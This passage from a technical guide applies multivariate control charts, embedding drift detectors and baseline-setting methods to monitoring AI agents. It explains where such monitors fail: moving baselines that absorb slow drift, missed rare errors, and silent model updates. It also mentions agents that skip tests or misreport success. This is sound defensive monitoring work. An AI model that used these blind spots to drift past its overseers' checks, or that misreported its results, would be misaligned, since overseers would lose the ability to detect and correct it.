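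Hotelling's T-squared measures this kind of deviation. The statistician Harold Hotelling published it in 1947, with bombsights as his application. The formula is

T² = (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**).

Here **x** is the list of new measurements and **μ** the list of their usual averages, so **x** − **μ** is the list of deviations. The ᵀ turns that list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. **Σ** is the covariance matrix, a table of each variable's variance and each pair's covariance. Multiplying by its inverse, **Σ**⁻¹, adjusts the deviations for their usual spread and correlation, so a combination of deviations counts for more when the variables rarely move together in that way.

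For two standardised variables with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The point (2, 2) gives (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36, or 4.4. For (2, −2), the middle term changes sign, and the result is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40. If the data are normal and the team knows the true averages and covariances, T² for an unchanged process has a 0.27% chance of exceeding 11.8, the same false-alarm rate as three-sigma limits. With 11.8 as the limit, only the second trajectory triggers an alarm.

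T² can also prevent alarms. A ticket with 71 tool calls exceeds the limit on the tool-call chart, but if the agent also changed 11 files, T² is only 9.6.

*Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) illustrates the problem with two measurements of product quality whose correlation is −0.94. A customer complained about one lot whose measurements were both within their limits, but had accepted other lots with values much further from the target. Only a plot of the two measurements against each other showed that the bad lot was unusual.

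### Small changes in several variables

T² uses only the latest point, so it is slow to detect small changes. Suppose a prompt edit makes the ticket agent less efficient, so that its daily average number of tool calls rises by half a standard error and its daily average number of changed files falls by half a standard error. A T² chart of the two averages would signal on about 5% of days, so it would take about 20 days on average to detect the change.

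The multivariate EWMA keeps a fading average of each variable's deviations,

**Z**(t) = r(**x**(t) − **μ**) + (1 − r)**Z**(t − 1),

and calculates T² for these averages. Their covariance matrix settles at r/(2 − r) times **Σ**. With r = 0.1 that is one nineteenth, so a lasting shift eventually counts for 19 times as much as it does on the ordinary T² chart. At a similar false-alarm rate, the multivariate EWMA would detect the less efficient agent in about six or seven days.

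A monitor that combines observations over time has to average the deviations before squaring them. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) reports that a CUSUM of successive T² values performs poorly. T² is positive whichever way a point deviates, so random deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Like its single-variable version, the multivariate EWMA can be slow to signal a change if its average had already moved in the opposite direction, so Bersimis and colleagues suggest using a T² chart alongside it.

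### Distance within the pattern and distance from it

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original variables with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most. Each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. For tool calls and changed files, the first component is the sum of the two standardised counts divided by √2, and its variance is 1.8. The second is their difference divided by √2, and its variance is 0.2. The first component accounts for 90% of the total variance and roughly measures the size of a ticket.

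A team keeps the first few principal components and monitors two statistics. T² on these components measures how far a trajectory lies from the average within the usual pattern. The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the trajectory lies from that pattern. To calculate SPE, the team predicts each variable from the components and adds up the squared errors.

| Trajectory, in standard deviations | T² on both variables | T² on the first component | SPE |
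|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2): 60 tool calls, 10 files | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| (2, −2): 60 tool calls, 2 files | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| (6, 6): 100 tool calls, 18 files | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Upper limit (0.27% false alarms) | 11.8 | 9 | 1.8 |

The last two trajectories have the same T² on both variables but need different responses. One comes from a very large ticket and has the usual ratio of files to tool calls, so the team might split up a ticket like that next time. The other has an unusual ratio, so someone should look for a loop or a broken tool.

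Dropping the small components from T² also prevents some trivial alarms. T² divides each component's square by its variance, so MacGregor and Kourti warn that slight deviations in components with tiny variances can trigger an alarm while hardly affecting the data. Suppose an agent's log includes its token count and the cost of those tokens, and the two have a correlation of 0.9999. A gap of only 0.05 standard deviations between them would push T² over its limit, so a small price change could make every trajectory look abnormal.

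MacGregor and Kourti's study of chemical batches closely parallels the monitoring of agent trajectories, because each batch produces a sequence of measurements and its quality is known only hours later. They had data from 25 batches, with ten variables measured at 83 points in each. The producer had classified two of the batches as bad. They built a PCA model from the 23 good batches and replayed the bad ones through it. For one bad batch, the SPE was above its 95% limit almost throughout, and T² crossed its limit after 15 of the 83 points. The model also flagged the other early. Two bad batches are too few to establish a detection rate, and MacGregor and Kourti say that reliable limits usually need more than 50 good ones.

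### What each extra variable costs

Including every logged variable in a combined monitor can make it much worse. The table covers a case where one variable shifts by four standard deviations and the others don't change. It assumes independent, normal variables with known averages and spreads, and a total false-alarm rate of 0.27% per point.

| Number of variables | T² limit | Shift detected on the next point by T² | Shift detected by separate charts |
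|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 11.8 | 76% | 79% |
| 10 | 26.9 | 41% | 64% |
| 50 | 82.3 | 11% | 49% |

T² adds up the squared deviations of all 50 variables, so their random variation alone brings the total to about 50 on an ordinary day and pushes the limit up to 82.3. The shift adds only 16 on average, which is usually too little to reach the limit. Fifty separate charts each need wider limits than a single chart would, at about 4.04 standard deviations, to keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.27%, but the other 49 variables don't add noise to the chart of the one that shifted.

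The result reverses if a fault affects every variable slightly. If all 50 variables shift by one standard deviation, T² detects the change on the next point about 85% of the time, compared with about 6% for the separate charts. The choice between them depends on how many variables a typical fault affects. *Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers* (2021) calls it reasonable to assume that assignable causes usually affect only a small portion of the variables. An expired password fits this assumption because it disrupts calls to one tool. A new model version may change dozens of behaviours at once, so T² has a better chance than separate charts of detecting it.

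Monitoring correlated variables together can help detect a deviation even when only one of them shifts. If the ticket agent's tool calls rise by two standard deviations and the number of files it changes stays the same, the tool-call chart signals on about 16% of trajectories, while T² signals on about half. The number of changed files helps predict the number of tool calls, which makes the excess easier to detect. A variable unrelated to the others and to any likely fault only adds noise.

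Monitoring more variables also requires more baseline data. For 50 variables, the covariance matrix contains 1,275 different variances and covariances. If a team estimates them from 100 trajectories, the formula that Bersimis and colleagues give raises the T² limit from 82 to about 220.

### Finding the cause of a signal

If T² rises to 95 on a chart of 50 variables, an engineer learns only that something is unusual, whereas an alarm on a chart of skipped checks shows where to look. The cause might be a broken tool, a new customer or an improvement in the agent, and because T² is never negative, it doesn't show whether things got better or worse. Each possibility needs a different response, so even after a correct alarm, the team may only be able to read trajectories at random.

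One remedy is to divide T² into contributions from individual variables, but the result depends on the order of the variables. If a trajectory's number of tool calls is three standard deviations above average and its number of changed files is average, T² is 25.

- With tool calls first, they contribute 9. Given that many tool calls, the agent should have changed more files than usual, and the shortfall contributes the other 16.
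- With files first, they contribute nothing. Given an average number of files, the agent made far too many tool calls, and that excess contributes all 25.

Both calculations are correct, but the first attributes most of the signal to a file count that is exactly average, while the second attributes all of it to tool calls. Ten variables can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Bersimis and colleagues consider this kind of decomposition the most promising of the methods they review, but they describe interpreting signals as an open problem.

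Contribution plots show which variables add most to the SPE or to an unusual component. In MacGregor and Kourti's simulation of a plastics reactor, deposits gradually built up in the second section, and both statistics signalled before laboratory results on the product were available. The largest contributions came from the temperature of the mixture leaving that section and the temperature of its coolant, which pointed to a problem with heat transfer. MacGregor and Kourti say such plots narrow the search for a cause but don't prove it. A fault in one variable can also raise the contributions of others that the model predicts from it.

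The components are easier to interpret if they correspond to something recognisable. In JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, three components explain over 94% of the variation in 13 measurements. They correspond to colour, vertical size and horizontal size, so an engineer knows what to check first when one of them is unusual. An agent's components may not have such clear meanings. The third, for example, might combine latency, file reads and apologies.

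A third method uses regression to predict each variable from the others and charts the prediction error. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) traces these regression-adjusted charts to work by Hawkins in 1991. For the trajectory with 60 tool calls and 2 files, the predicted file count is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average. The actual count is 2 below, so the error is 3.6. Such errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.6, so this one is six standard deviations from normal. The alarm can now be traced to a specific problem, which is that the agent changed far too few files for the number of tool calls it made.

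### Embeddings as hundreds of variables

Much of an agent's output is text. An embedding turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, computed by a model so that similar texts usually have similar lists. A monitor can treat each number as a variable and test whether an agent's messages have changed as a group. Researchers have applied the same idea to whole groups of agents. With 384 numbers, a common length, the covariance matrix has 73,920 different entries, which makes an ordinary T² chart impractical.

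*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality software, describes two simpler measures. One is the distance between the average embedding of the new texts and that of the reference texts. The other is MMD, one of the drift detectors in Singh's study, which compares how similar texts are within each set with how similar they are between the sets.

The distance between average embeddings measures how far the typical text has moved, which can depend more on style than on substance. Suppose one summary in a thousand becomes false and its embedding moves by a distance *D*. The average then moves by at most *D*/1,000. If a prompt edit makes every summary slightly more formal and moves each embedding by *D*/100 in the same direction, the average moves at least ten times as far, although no customer is worse off. *D* itself may be small even for a serious error,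 because a summary that reports passing tests shares its topic and most of its words with one that reports failing tests.

A set of texts might change without moving its average, for example by splitting into two tight clusters on opposite sides of it. Topological methods try to detect such changes in shape. One of them joins texts into clusters, starting with the closest, and records the distance at which each pair of clusters merges. It then measures how much these distances have changed since the reference period.

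*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) compared eight topological measures with six classical ones on two datasets and two embedding models. Yang designed the changes to be harder than usual to detect from the average embedding.

| Type of drift | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtopic reweighting | The mix of subtopics, with the average roughly fixed | Classical methods did better |
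| Style perturbation | The style of the texts | All methods were only moderately good |
| Geometric reorganisation | The arrangement of the embeddings, with the average exactly fixed | The best topological measure had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best classical method |

For an agent, the first type might be more refund requests and fewer login problems. Such changes are probably more common than a pure change of shape, so the topological measure works better as a supplement than a replacement. Its advantage may be modest in practice. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.858 would give about 21% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 0.782 would give about 11%.

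The classical method's settings may matter as much as the choice of method. MMD has a bandwidth, roughly the distance within which two texts count as similar. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, made sets of 200 embedded newsgroup posts less diverse, then adjusted them to restore their original mean and covariance. MMD had an AUROC of 0.60, close to chance, with a common default bandwidth, but it separated the changed sets perfectly with a bandwidth a quarter as large. In further experiments, the best bandwidth was typically about the size of the changed region, a size that teams rarely know in advance.

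Kaleche also found large differences between topological measures. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one detected none of the changed sets and another detected 75%. MMD with a suitable bandwidth detected all of them, and so did kurtosis, a simple measure of how much of the variation comes from extreme points. Kurtosis took less than a hundredth of the computing time of the topological measures. The change was artificial, but a team should probably try fast statistics like kurtosis first.

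An embedding alarm is also hard to diagnose, because the individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning a person could name. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that partly solves this by also showing which categories of input have changed most. A team running an agent could similarly compare embeddings within each kind of task, such as refunds or password resets. The team would then know which messages to read, though not what was wrong with them.

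### One combined statistic or a few chosen charts

One reason to use a combined statistic is that nobody can list every relationship that might break. It also has a single false-alarm rate and can detect a fault that shifts many variables slightly. A test at Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company, seems to support this approach. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows and monitored 11 variables. Separate tests on each variable raised an alarm at every point, whether or not anything had changed. A joint MMD test detected 80.4% of the stronger changes, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

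However, the separate tests failed because some columns behaved like identification numbers, and their values differed between the samples for reasons unrelated to the inserted changes. Pullu and colleagues kept these columns deliberately, but anyone choosing variables for their meaning would have left them out. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that separate tests with a Bonferroni correction worked very well in a simulation where the averages of all the variables shifted.

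The joint test also had trouble with rare changes. When the inserted change flipped between 0.29% and 0.57% of one constructed variable's values, MMD could no longer reliably tell changed data from unchanged data. Many consequential agent errors are much rarer than that.

Applying T² to single trajectories makes rare events stand out, regardless of how harmful they are. Suppose one trajectory in 100,000 deletes a customer's data, and one in 100,000 uses an obscure tool for formatting dates. If each is a yes-or-no variable unrelated to the others, either event alone adds about 100,000 to T². Weighting events by severity, such as counting each deletion as 100 instead of 1, doesn't change T², because T² divides each variable by its own spread.

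PCA results depend on how the variables are scaled, and MacGregor and Kourti suggest scaling them by specification limits or relative importance. This gives important variables more influence on the components, but someone still has to decide which variables are important. Adding more signals doesn't replace that decision, and CURA became less accurate when its developers combined all its signals.

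For most agent teams, a few charts chosen for their meaning are the better default, provided that some of them cover relationships between variables. The ticket agent's team could chart the number of changed files given the number of tool calls, and the number of test runs given the number of edits. It could also compare the agent's claims of success with test results. Each chart is tied to a particular fault, so the team can decide in advance who should respond and how many false alarms to accept.

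A combined statistic is still useful for detecting faults nobody thought of. The team could calculate T² and the SPE from perhaps ten operational and behavioural variables, excluding near-duplicates and identification numbers. Since the cause wouldn't be clear from a signal alone, the first response should be automatic. Software could list the variables that contributed most, check for recent changes to the model or prompt, and select a few of the most unusual trajectories for someone to read. If reviewers keep finding the same fault in those trajectories, the team can give it its own chart.

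## Deciding what counts as normal when agents keep changing

Most of the charts described so far compare an agent with its own past, whether the baseline is ten days of failure counts or the covariance matrix behind a T² chart. This assumes that the agent was working acceptably when the team collected the data, that it will keep behaving that way unless something goes wrong, and that someone can find out why if its behaviour departs from the baseline. A factory can often justify these assumptions because a stamping press changes slowly and its operators know when they adjusted it. Agents change faster, and the people monitoring them may not hear about the changes.

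### What a baseline assumes

A baseline can record a fault as normal. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, according to Anthropic, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions. A team that collected its baseline in those two weeks would have treated forgetful, repetitive behaviour as normal, and its monitor might have flagged the fix as a deviation. Agents that keep a memory between tasks can also acquire faults as they work. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program and stores it as standard procedure.

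An agent's behaviour often departs from its baseline for good reasons. If the ticket agent gets a search tool that replaces ten file reads with one query, a chart of its tool calls will raise a false alarm. New kinds of tasks can also cause false alarms. Model updates are harder to handle because some arrive unannounced. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe providers that change a model's weights, safety rules or servers but keep its name. In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the failure.

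The cause of a change in behaviour can be hard to find, even for the company responsible for it. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug. The bug had passed code review and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. A company that rents the model knows much less, and Chishti and colleagues point out that it can't easily tell whether a change came from new weights, new safety rules, different servers or chance.

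Good records make it easier to find out why an agent's behaviour changed. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a legal agent that starts citing superseded cases after a faulty update fills its database with old case law. If the log includes the database's version and refresh date, an engineer can connect the outdated citations to the update.

### Fixed and moving baselines

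A fixed baseline uses data from one period, and its limits stay the same until someone changes them. A moving baseline uses the most recent data, such as the last 30 days, so its limits change with every new point.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared the two on a simulated group of agents that learn from one another. Their method reduces the whole group's answers to one plotted number per round:

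1. Every agent answers the same set of questions, and a model computes an embedding of each answer.
2. The method measures how far apart the answers are for every pair of agents and rounds, such as agent 2 in round 100 and agent 4 in round 350.
3. It places every agent, in every round, on a line so that the gaps match those distances as closely as possible.
4. It then compares the agents' positions between rounds and places the rounds themselves on a line. A round's position is the number on the chart.

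The number shows only how much the group's answers have changed, not whether they have become better or worse.

The simulation tested five GPT-4o-mini agents on 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers. The answers to the other ten, such as "What is the weather today?", each had a 4% chance of changing in every round. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an answer they already had soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance, while agents that favoured recent memories did substantially better.

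With a fixed baseline from rounds 100 to 300, the plotted number drifted downwards and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were only keeping up with the changing answers. About 80 answers would have changed in any 200 rounds, so the fixed baseline was soon out of date. The number stayed largely within the limits when the baseline moved to cover the previous 200 rounds.

These agents were much simpler than a coding agent, with no planning and no tools beyond a store of remembered answers. Helm and colleagues also calculated the positions from all rounds at once. A live monitor can't use rounds that haven't happened yet, so it would have to fix the positions using a reference period and would again depend on that period having been healthy.

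### What a moving baseline absorbs

The moving baseline has a serious cost. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises by δ and stays there. After *n* points at the new rate, a moving baseline of *w* points contains *n* of them, so its own average has risen by *n*δ/*w*. The shift that remains visible is

δ × (1 − *n*/*w*),

which reaches zero when *n* = *w*. Helm and colleagues prove that from then on, if the points are independent and only their average has changed, an alarm is no more likely than if nothing had happened.

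If the ticket agent's failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, the p-chart with fixed limits has about a 68% chance of signalling within 30 days, and the chance keeps growing after that. With a 30-day moving baseline, the chance of signalling within 30 days is about 33%. By then the baseline has risen to 12%, so the chart will probably never signal the rise. A CUSUM has the same problem if its usual value comes from a moving window, because it can accumulate evidence only until the window fills with data from after the rise.

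Teams can create a moving baseline by accident. JMP's *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now* warns that many chart owners let their software recalculate the control limits with each new observation, which can hide a lasting shift indefinitely. With a moving baseline, any change that is slow enough can go unflagged, whether or not it is harmful.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both avoid false alarms during legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. They have not proved this, and their results cover only fixed and moving baselines, under simplifying assumptions that their simulation doesn't fully meet. The conjecture seems most plausible for monitors that measure only whether behaviour has changed. A monitor that can check some answers for correctness has more information. In the simulation, accuracy on the 40 permanent questions stayed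 near perfect while the agents learned, so a fixed baseline for that accuracy would probably have raised few false alarms.

### A frozen baseline alongside the moving one

A team can use a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a frozen baseline, checked less often, to catch gradual ones. Suppose the ticket agent's team freezes the 10% failure rate as a baseline and compares the agent with it once a month. With about 6,000 tickets a month, the standard error is 0.39 percentage points and the upper limit is 11.2%. If the true rate has reached 12%, the monthly check will signal about 98% of the time, however slowly the rate rose.

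NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* recommends freezing a baseline only if it shows no sign of assignable causes. Frozen baselines work best for failures, skipped identity checks and other variables whose acceptable level doesn't depend on how the agent works. If users can tolerate a failure rate of 10% but not 14%, a rise to 14% is unacceptable however slowly it happens. For these variables, the team can replace the frozen average with an acceptance limit, which can be set without data from a healthy period. Tool calls, message length and latency can have moving baselines. A frozen baseline for tool calls would signal after every major model update and might never stop.

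A team can also monitor the memories of agents that learn. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a model that scores each retrieved memory by its likely effect on the agent's behaviour and neutralises the risky ones before the agent acts. The developers choose the threshold on labelled examples and freeze it before deployment, so it doesn't shift as the agent's memories gradually worsen. But the examples may not cover the kinds of bad memory the agent later acquires.

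### Reference tasks

Live traffic and the agent both change, so a shift in a chart could come from either. With a fixed set of reference tasks, only the agent can have changed, provided that the tools and scoring stay the same. The anchors used to test a judge work the same way.

Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping tasks by risk and setting a separate standard for each group. A release gate then holds back an update for review if any group misses its standard. They tried 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but tasks that required strictly formatted output changed much more, a difference that one overall score could have hidden.

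Chishti and colleagues give an example of a gate that requires 100% of outputs to have a valid format. If a group has eight prompts and the team runs each five times, a model that makes a formatting mistake in 1% of outputs will fail this gate on about a third of attempts, so the team could easily reject a new version that is as good as the old one. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody has settled how many repetitions are enough.

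A team can also compare two versions directly. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A change is not necessarily a failure, but it shows which requests someone should inspect. Chance also affects this measure. If an agent passes a borderline request to a person 20% of the time, two attempts by the same version will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The team should therefore run the old version twice and use the rate at which the two runs differ as the baseline.

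Reference tasks can miss real faults. Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the decline that users reported in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In April 2026, an instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one of them. RADE recommends adding new tasks to each test, which helps with changes in customers' requests but requires people to keep writing and checking tasks.

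### New limits after a known change

When a team knows that the agent has changed, it can set a new baseline. Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, passes on four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

- Do the data behave distinctly differently from before?
- Is the reason known?
- Is the new behaviour desirable?
- Should it continue?

The team should set new limits only if the answers to all four questions are yes. If a new model version makes the ticket agent use fewer tool calls and fix just as many bugs, the team can revise the tool-call chart. If the new version skips half its tests, the answer to the third question is no, and the team should correct the agent and keep the old limits.

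NHS England's *Making data count* (2019) shows what happens when people revise limits too early or not at all. Its example uses dice to imitate weekly treatment results. The first 15 weeks are ordinary rolls, the next 12 are rolls plus 20, and the last three come from a different die and fall to between 14 and 16. Someone who recalculates the limits from only the first four higher weeks gets three false signals by week 27. Someone who never recalculates them misses the fall in the last three weeks, because those results are still far above the old average. Limits based on all 12 higher weeks reveal the fall.

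The false-alarm rate of new three-sigma limits depends on how many points a team uses to estimate them. For *w* independent, normally distributed points, Helm and colleagues give the rate as the probability that a variable with Student's *t*-distribution and *w* − 1 degrees of freedom lies further from zero than 3√(*w*/(*w* + 1)).

| Points in the baseline | False-alarm rate per new point |
|---|---|
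| 4 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 0.3% |

This fits Wheeler's advice that limits begin to stabilise at 15 to 20 values and are hardly worth revising after 50. However, the rates are averages over many possible baselines, so a team with an unlucky baseline can get much worse rates.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose much stricter rules for agents at banks. If the model version changes, the bank suspends the agent, discards its baseline and builds a new one from fresh validation tests. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 samples and the lowest-risk ones 50. The samples must cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual ones. This is safe, but if a provider updates its model every month and each validation takes three days, the agent is out of service about a tenth of the time. The bank also has to know about the update,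 so the rule doesn't help with silent updates unless something else reveals them.

Recalibrating a monitor can introduce errors. The monitor that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose embeds an agent's written reasoning and compares the average of 500 baseline samples with the average of the latest 100. If the agent hasn't changed, the expected distance between the two averages is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut is to set the threshold by splitting the baseline in half and comparing the halves. Their expected distance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, which makes the threshold about a third too low. In a simulation with artificial embeddings, a monitor using this threshold flagged unchanged high-risk agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 drawn from the baseline fixed the problem.

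### Approving a new baseline

Software can detect that an agent's behaviour has settled at a new level but can't determine whether that level is acceptable, so a person should approve each new baseline before the monitor adopts it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a system in which users mark alerts as correct or false, and the software uses these marks to propose a new set of reference examples. It then tests both sets on the same data before replacing the old one, which guards against an update that makes the monitor worse.

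Narayanan and Nagaraj require people to check at least 10% of the baseline samples, or 50 for a high-risk agent. Checking 50 samples at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours. If the reviewers find no errors in 50 random samples, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 6%. Their approval is useful evidence about common faults but almost no evidence about an error that occurs once in 10,000 trajectories. Reviewers should also see how the new baseline differs from the previous one and from the original, because small changes that are each reasonable to approve can add up to a large one.

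### Charts that start without a baseline

Self-starting charts begin monitoring after only a few observations. They compare each new point with the earlier ones. If the point raises no alarm, they add it to their estimates of the average and spread. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, describes this as calibrating and testing at the same time.

Suppose a new version of the ticket agent averages 40, 42, 38, 41 and 39 tool calls per ticket on its first five days, and 45 on the sixth. The first five values have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 1.58, so 45 lies 3.2 standard deviations away and would cross ordinary three-sigma limits. A self-starting chart allows for how little data there is. It calculates

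*t* = (45 − 40) / (1.58 × √(1 + 1/5)) = 2.9

and compares the result with a *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value at least this far from zero about 4.5% of the time, which corresponds to only two standard deviations for a normal variable. The chart doesn't signal. It can pass the converted value of two to a CUSUM, which will signal if the following days are also high.

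An ordinary CUSUM makes no allowance for uncertain estimates, so it needs many hundreds of baseline readings, according to *CUSUM Average Run Length* (2019).

Self-starting charts are weakest when something goes wrong early. If a fault begins on the third day, most of the data that define normal will come from the faulty agent. Statisticians call the healthy period before a shift the learning time, and *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) treats it as important to how quickly such charts detect the shift. Zwetsloot and colleagues add that the charts require strict assumptions that may be impossible to verify. They cite a recommendation to recheck the early data once there is enough for a proper baseline study.

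Missed faults also damage later estimates. *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (2022) explains that updating makes the estimates more precise, but including data from an undetected fault can make the chart worse. Cautious methods are meant to keep most of the precision while updating more selectively. They reduce the risk of including faulty data but can't eliminate that risk, because a small fault may look ordinary at first.

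### A version nobody has seen before

On the first day of a new agent version, a monitor can still apply any check that doesn't depend on that version's history, such as the rule against deleting customer data, acceptance limits and reference tasks. It can't yet determine whether 33 tool calls per ticket is unusual for this version.

Data from earlier versions can make up for some of the missing data on a new one. Wheeler suggests combining the new average with the old spread when a process has moved to a new level but its spread has probably stayed the same. Suppose the old version's daily average number of tool calls had a standard deviation of 1.5, and the new version averages 33, 34 and 32 on its first three days. Using the old spread and allowing for uncertainty in the new average gives limits of 33 ± 5.2. Limits with the same false-alarm rate based on the three new values alone would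 be 33 ± 22, which is too wide to be useful. The narrower limits depend on the spread having stayed the same, so the team should check it again after 15 or 20 days.

A team can also use Bayesian methods to borrow an average from earlier versions. If those versions' failure rates typically differed from their 10% average by about two percentage points, that history counts as much as roughly 200 tickets with 20 failures. Suppose the new version fails on 30 of its first 200 tickets. The combined estimate is (20 + 30)/(200 + 200), or 12.5%, instead of the 15% observed. After 1,000 tickets at the same failure rate, the estimate is 14.2%, because the new data increasingly outweigh the old. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that statisticians don't yet understand well how much these methods improve control charts.

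Alarm thresholds are riskier to reuse. CURA's threshold, for example, did not transfer when its developers gave the agent a new planner. A judge's measured accuracy may not transfer either.

The best baseline is often the old version, while it is still running. If the company gives the new version a random 10% of tickets, both versions face the same customers, tools and outages, so the team doesn't need to assume that this month resembles last month. At 20 tickets a day, ten days of data give about an 85% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate with a three-sigma test, but a rise from 10% to 12% would almost certainly go unnoticed. After its 2026 incident, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. Slower releases give a monitor more data but delay improvements and fixes.

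Long-run measures such as the ARL are less informative when an agent version is in use only briefly. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) notes the same problem in factories that make small batches. Suppose the ticket agent's team replaces the model every 60 days and spends the first 20 collecting a baseline. If the failure rate then rises from 10% to 12%, the p-chart has about a 78% chance of signalling before the version is retired, even if the baseline is accurate. A team in this position should choose its charts by how likely they are to catch an important fault within the version's lifetime, and how much harm the fault would do before it is caught.

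## What deployments report

Researchers can calculate a monitor's recall on a benchmark because they know which trajectories are bad, whereas a company monitoring live work doesn't know this. It can find the monitor's precision by investigating the alarms, but to estimate recall it also has to look for bad trajectories among those that raised no alarm. Companies' published figures tend to be counts of alarms, so it matters who did the counting, what they counted and whether anyone looked for misses.

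### Ranking signals from thousands of charts

Factories were the first to have more charts than people could read. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that anyone who monitors many variables has to rank the signals so that the most critical problems get attention first. They cite two ways of doing this, one in JMP's software and one in IBM's semiconductor plants.

JMP uses past data to check whether the process behind each variable is stable and whether it meets its specification with room to spare. It judges stability by comparing long-run variance with short-run variance, and uses Ppk to measure the room to spare. An example with 464 semiconductor measurements gave the following results.

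| | Meets the specification comfortably | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 391 | 35 |
| Unstable | 24 | 14 |

An engineer would start with the 14 variables that are unstable and don't meet their specification. Control charts alone would also flag the 24 unstable variables that meet their specification, and would miss the 35 stable ones that don't. JMP classifies a process as unstable when its long-run variance is more than 1.5 times its short-run variance. It uses a fixed ratio because, with enough data, a significance test would classify almost every process as unstable.

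JMP also compares measurements before and after a change to the process. In one set of nearly 400 measurements, 247 had shifted by a statistically significant amount, but only 48 had clearly shifted by more than a tenth of their specification range. For 195 of the 247, or about four in five, the data showed that the shift was smaller than that, and so too small to matter by this standard.

JMP's developers have applied similar methods to their own software. They run 2,052 test scripts every day on various machines, which produces nearly 60,000 series of running times. A test may suddenly slow down because new code is inefficient, or speed up because it has stopped calculating some of its results. The developers looked for lasting shifts and found that many fell on the same day in November. Some statistical tests had slowed down, probably because of a new feature, and others had sped up, probably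 because someone had improved the code.

Busy computers also caused isolated extreme running times, so the method replaces any single point that lies far from both its neighbours with a more ordinary value. This makes sense for finding lasting shifts, but in agent monitoring it could hide the one day on which an agent deleted five customers' data.

*Statistical Monitoring of Multi-Stage Processes*, a 2016 slide deck by Emmanuel Yashchin of IBM, describes IBM's system for finding problems in a running plant where products pass through many operations. The system takes one measurement, such as an electrical loss, and sorts the products by the time each one went through a particular operation. It then repeats this for every other operation that might affect the measurement. If one operation went wrong at a certain moment, sorting by that operation's times should give the clearest shift, so engineers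 know where to look. A team could similarly sort the failures of an agent that keeps a memory by the date the agent stored the memories it used.

Each sorted series gets a CUSUM. The engineers specify an acceptable and an unacceptable level and set the reference value halfway between them, which gives the chart an indifference region. A separate Shewhart limit catches single extreme values. Yashchin recommends that the average run length at the acceptable level be more than 50 times the number of points in the series. A series at that level then has at most about a 2% chance of a false alarm from the CUSUM. Since 10,000 such series could still produce 200 false alarms, the system also needs a way to rank alarms.

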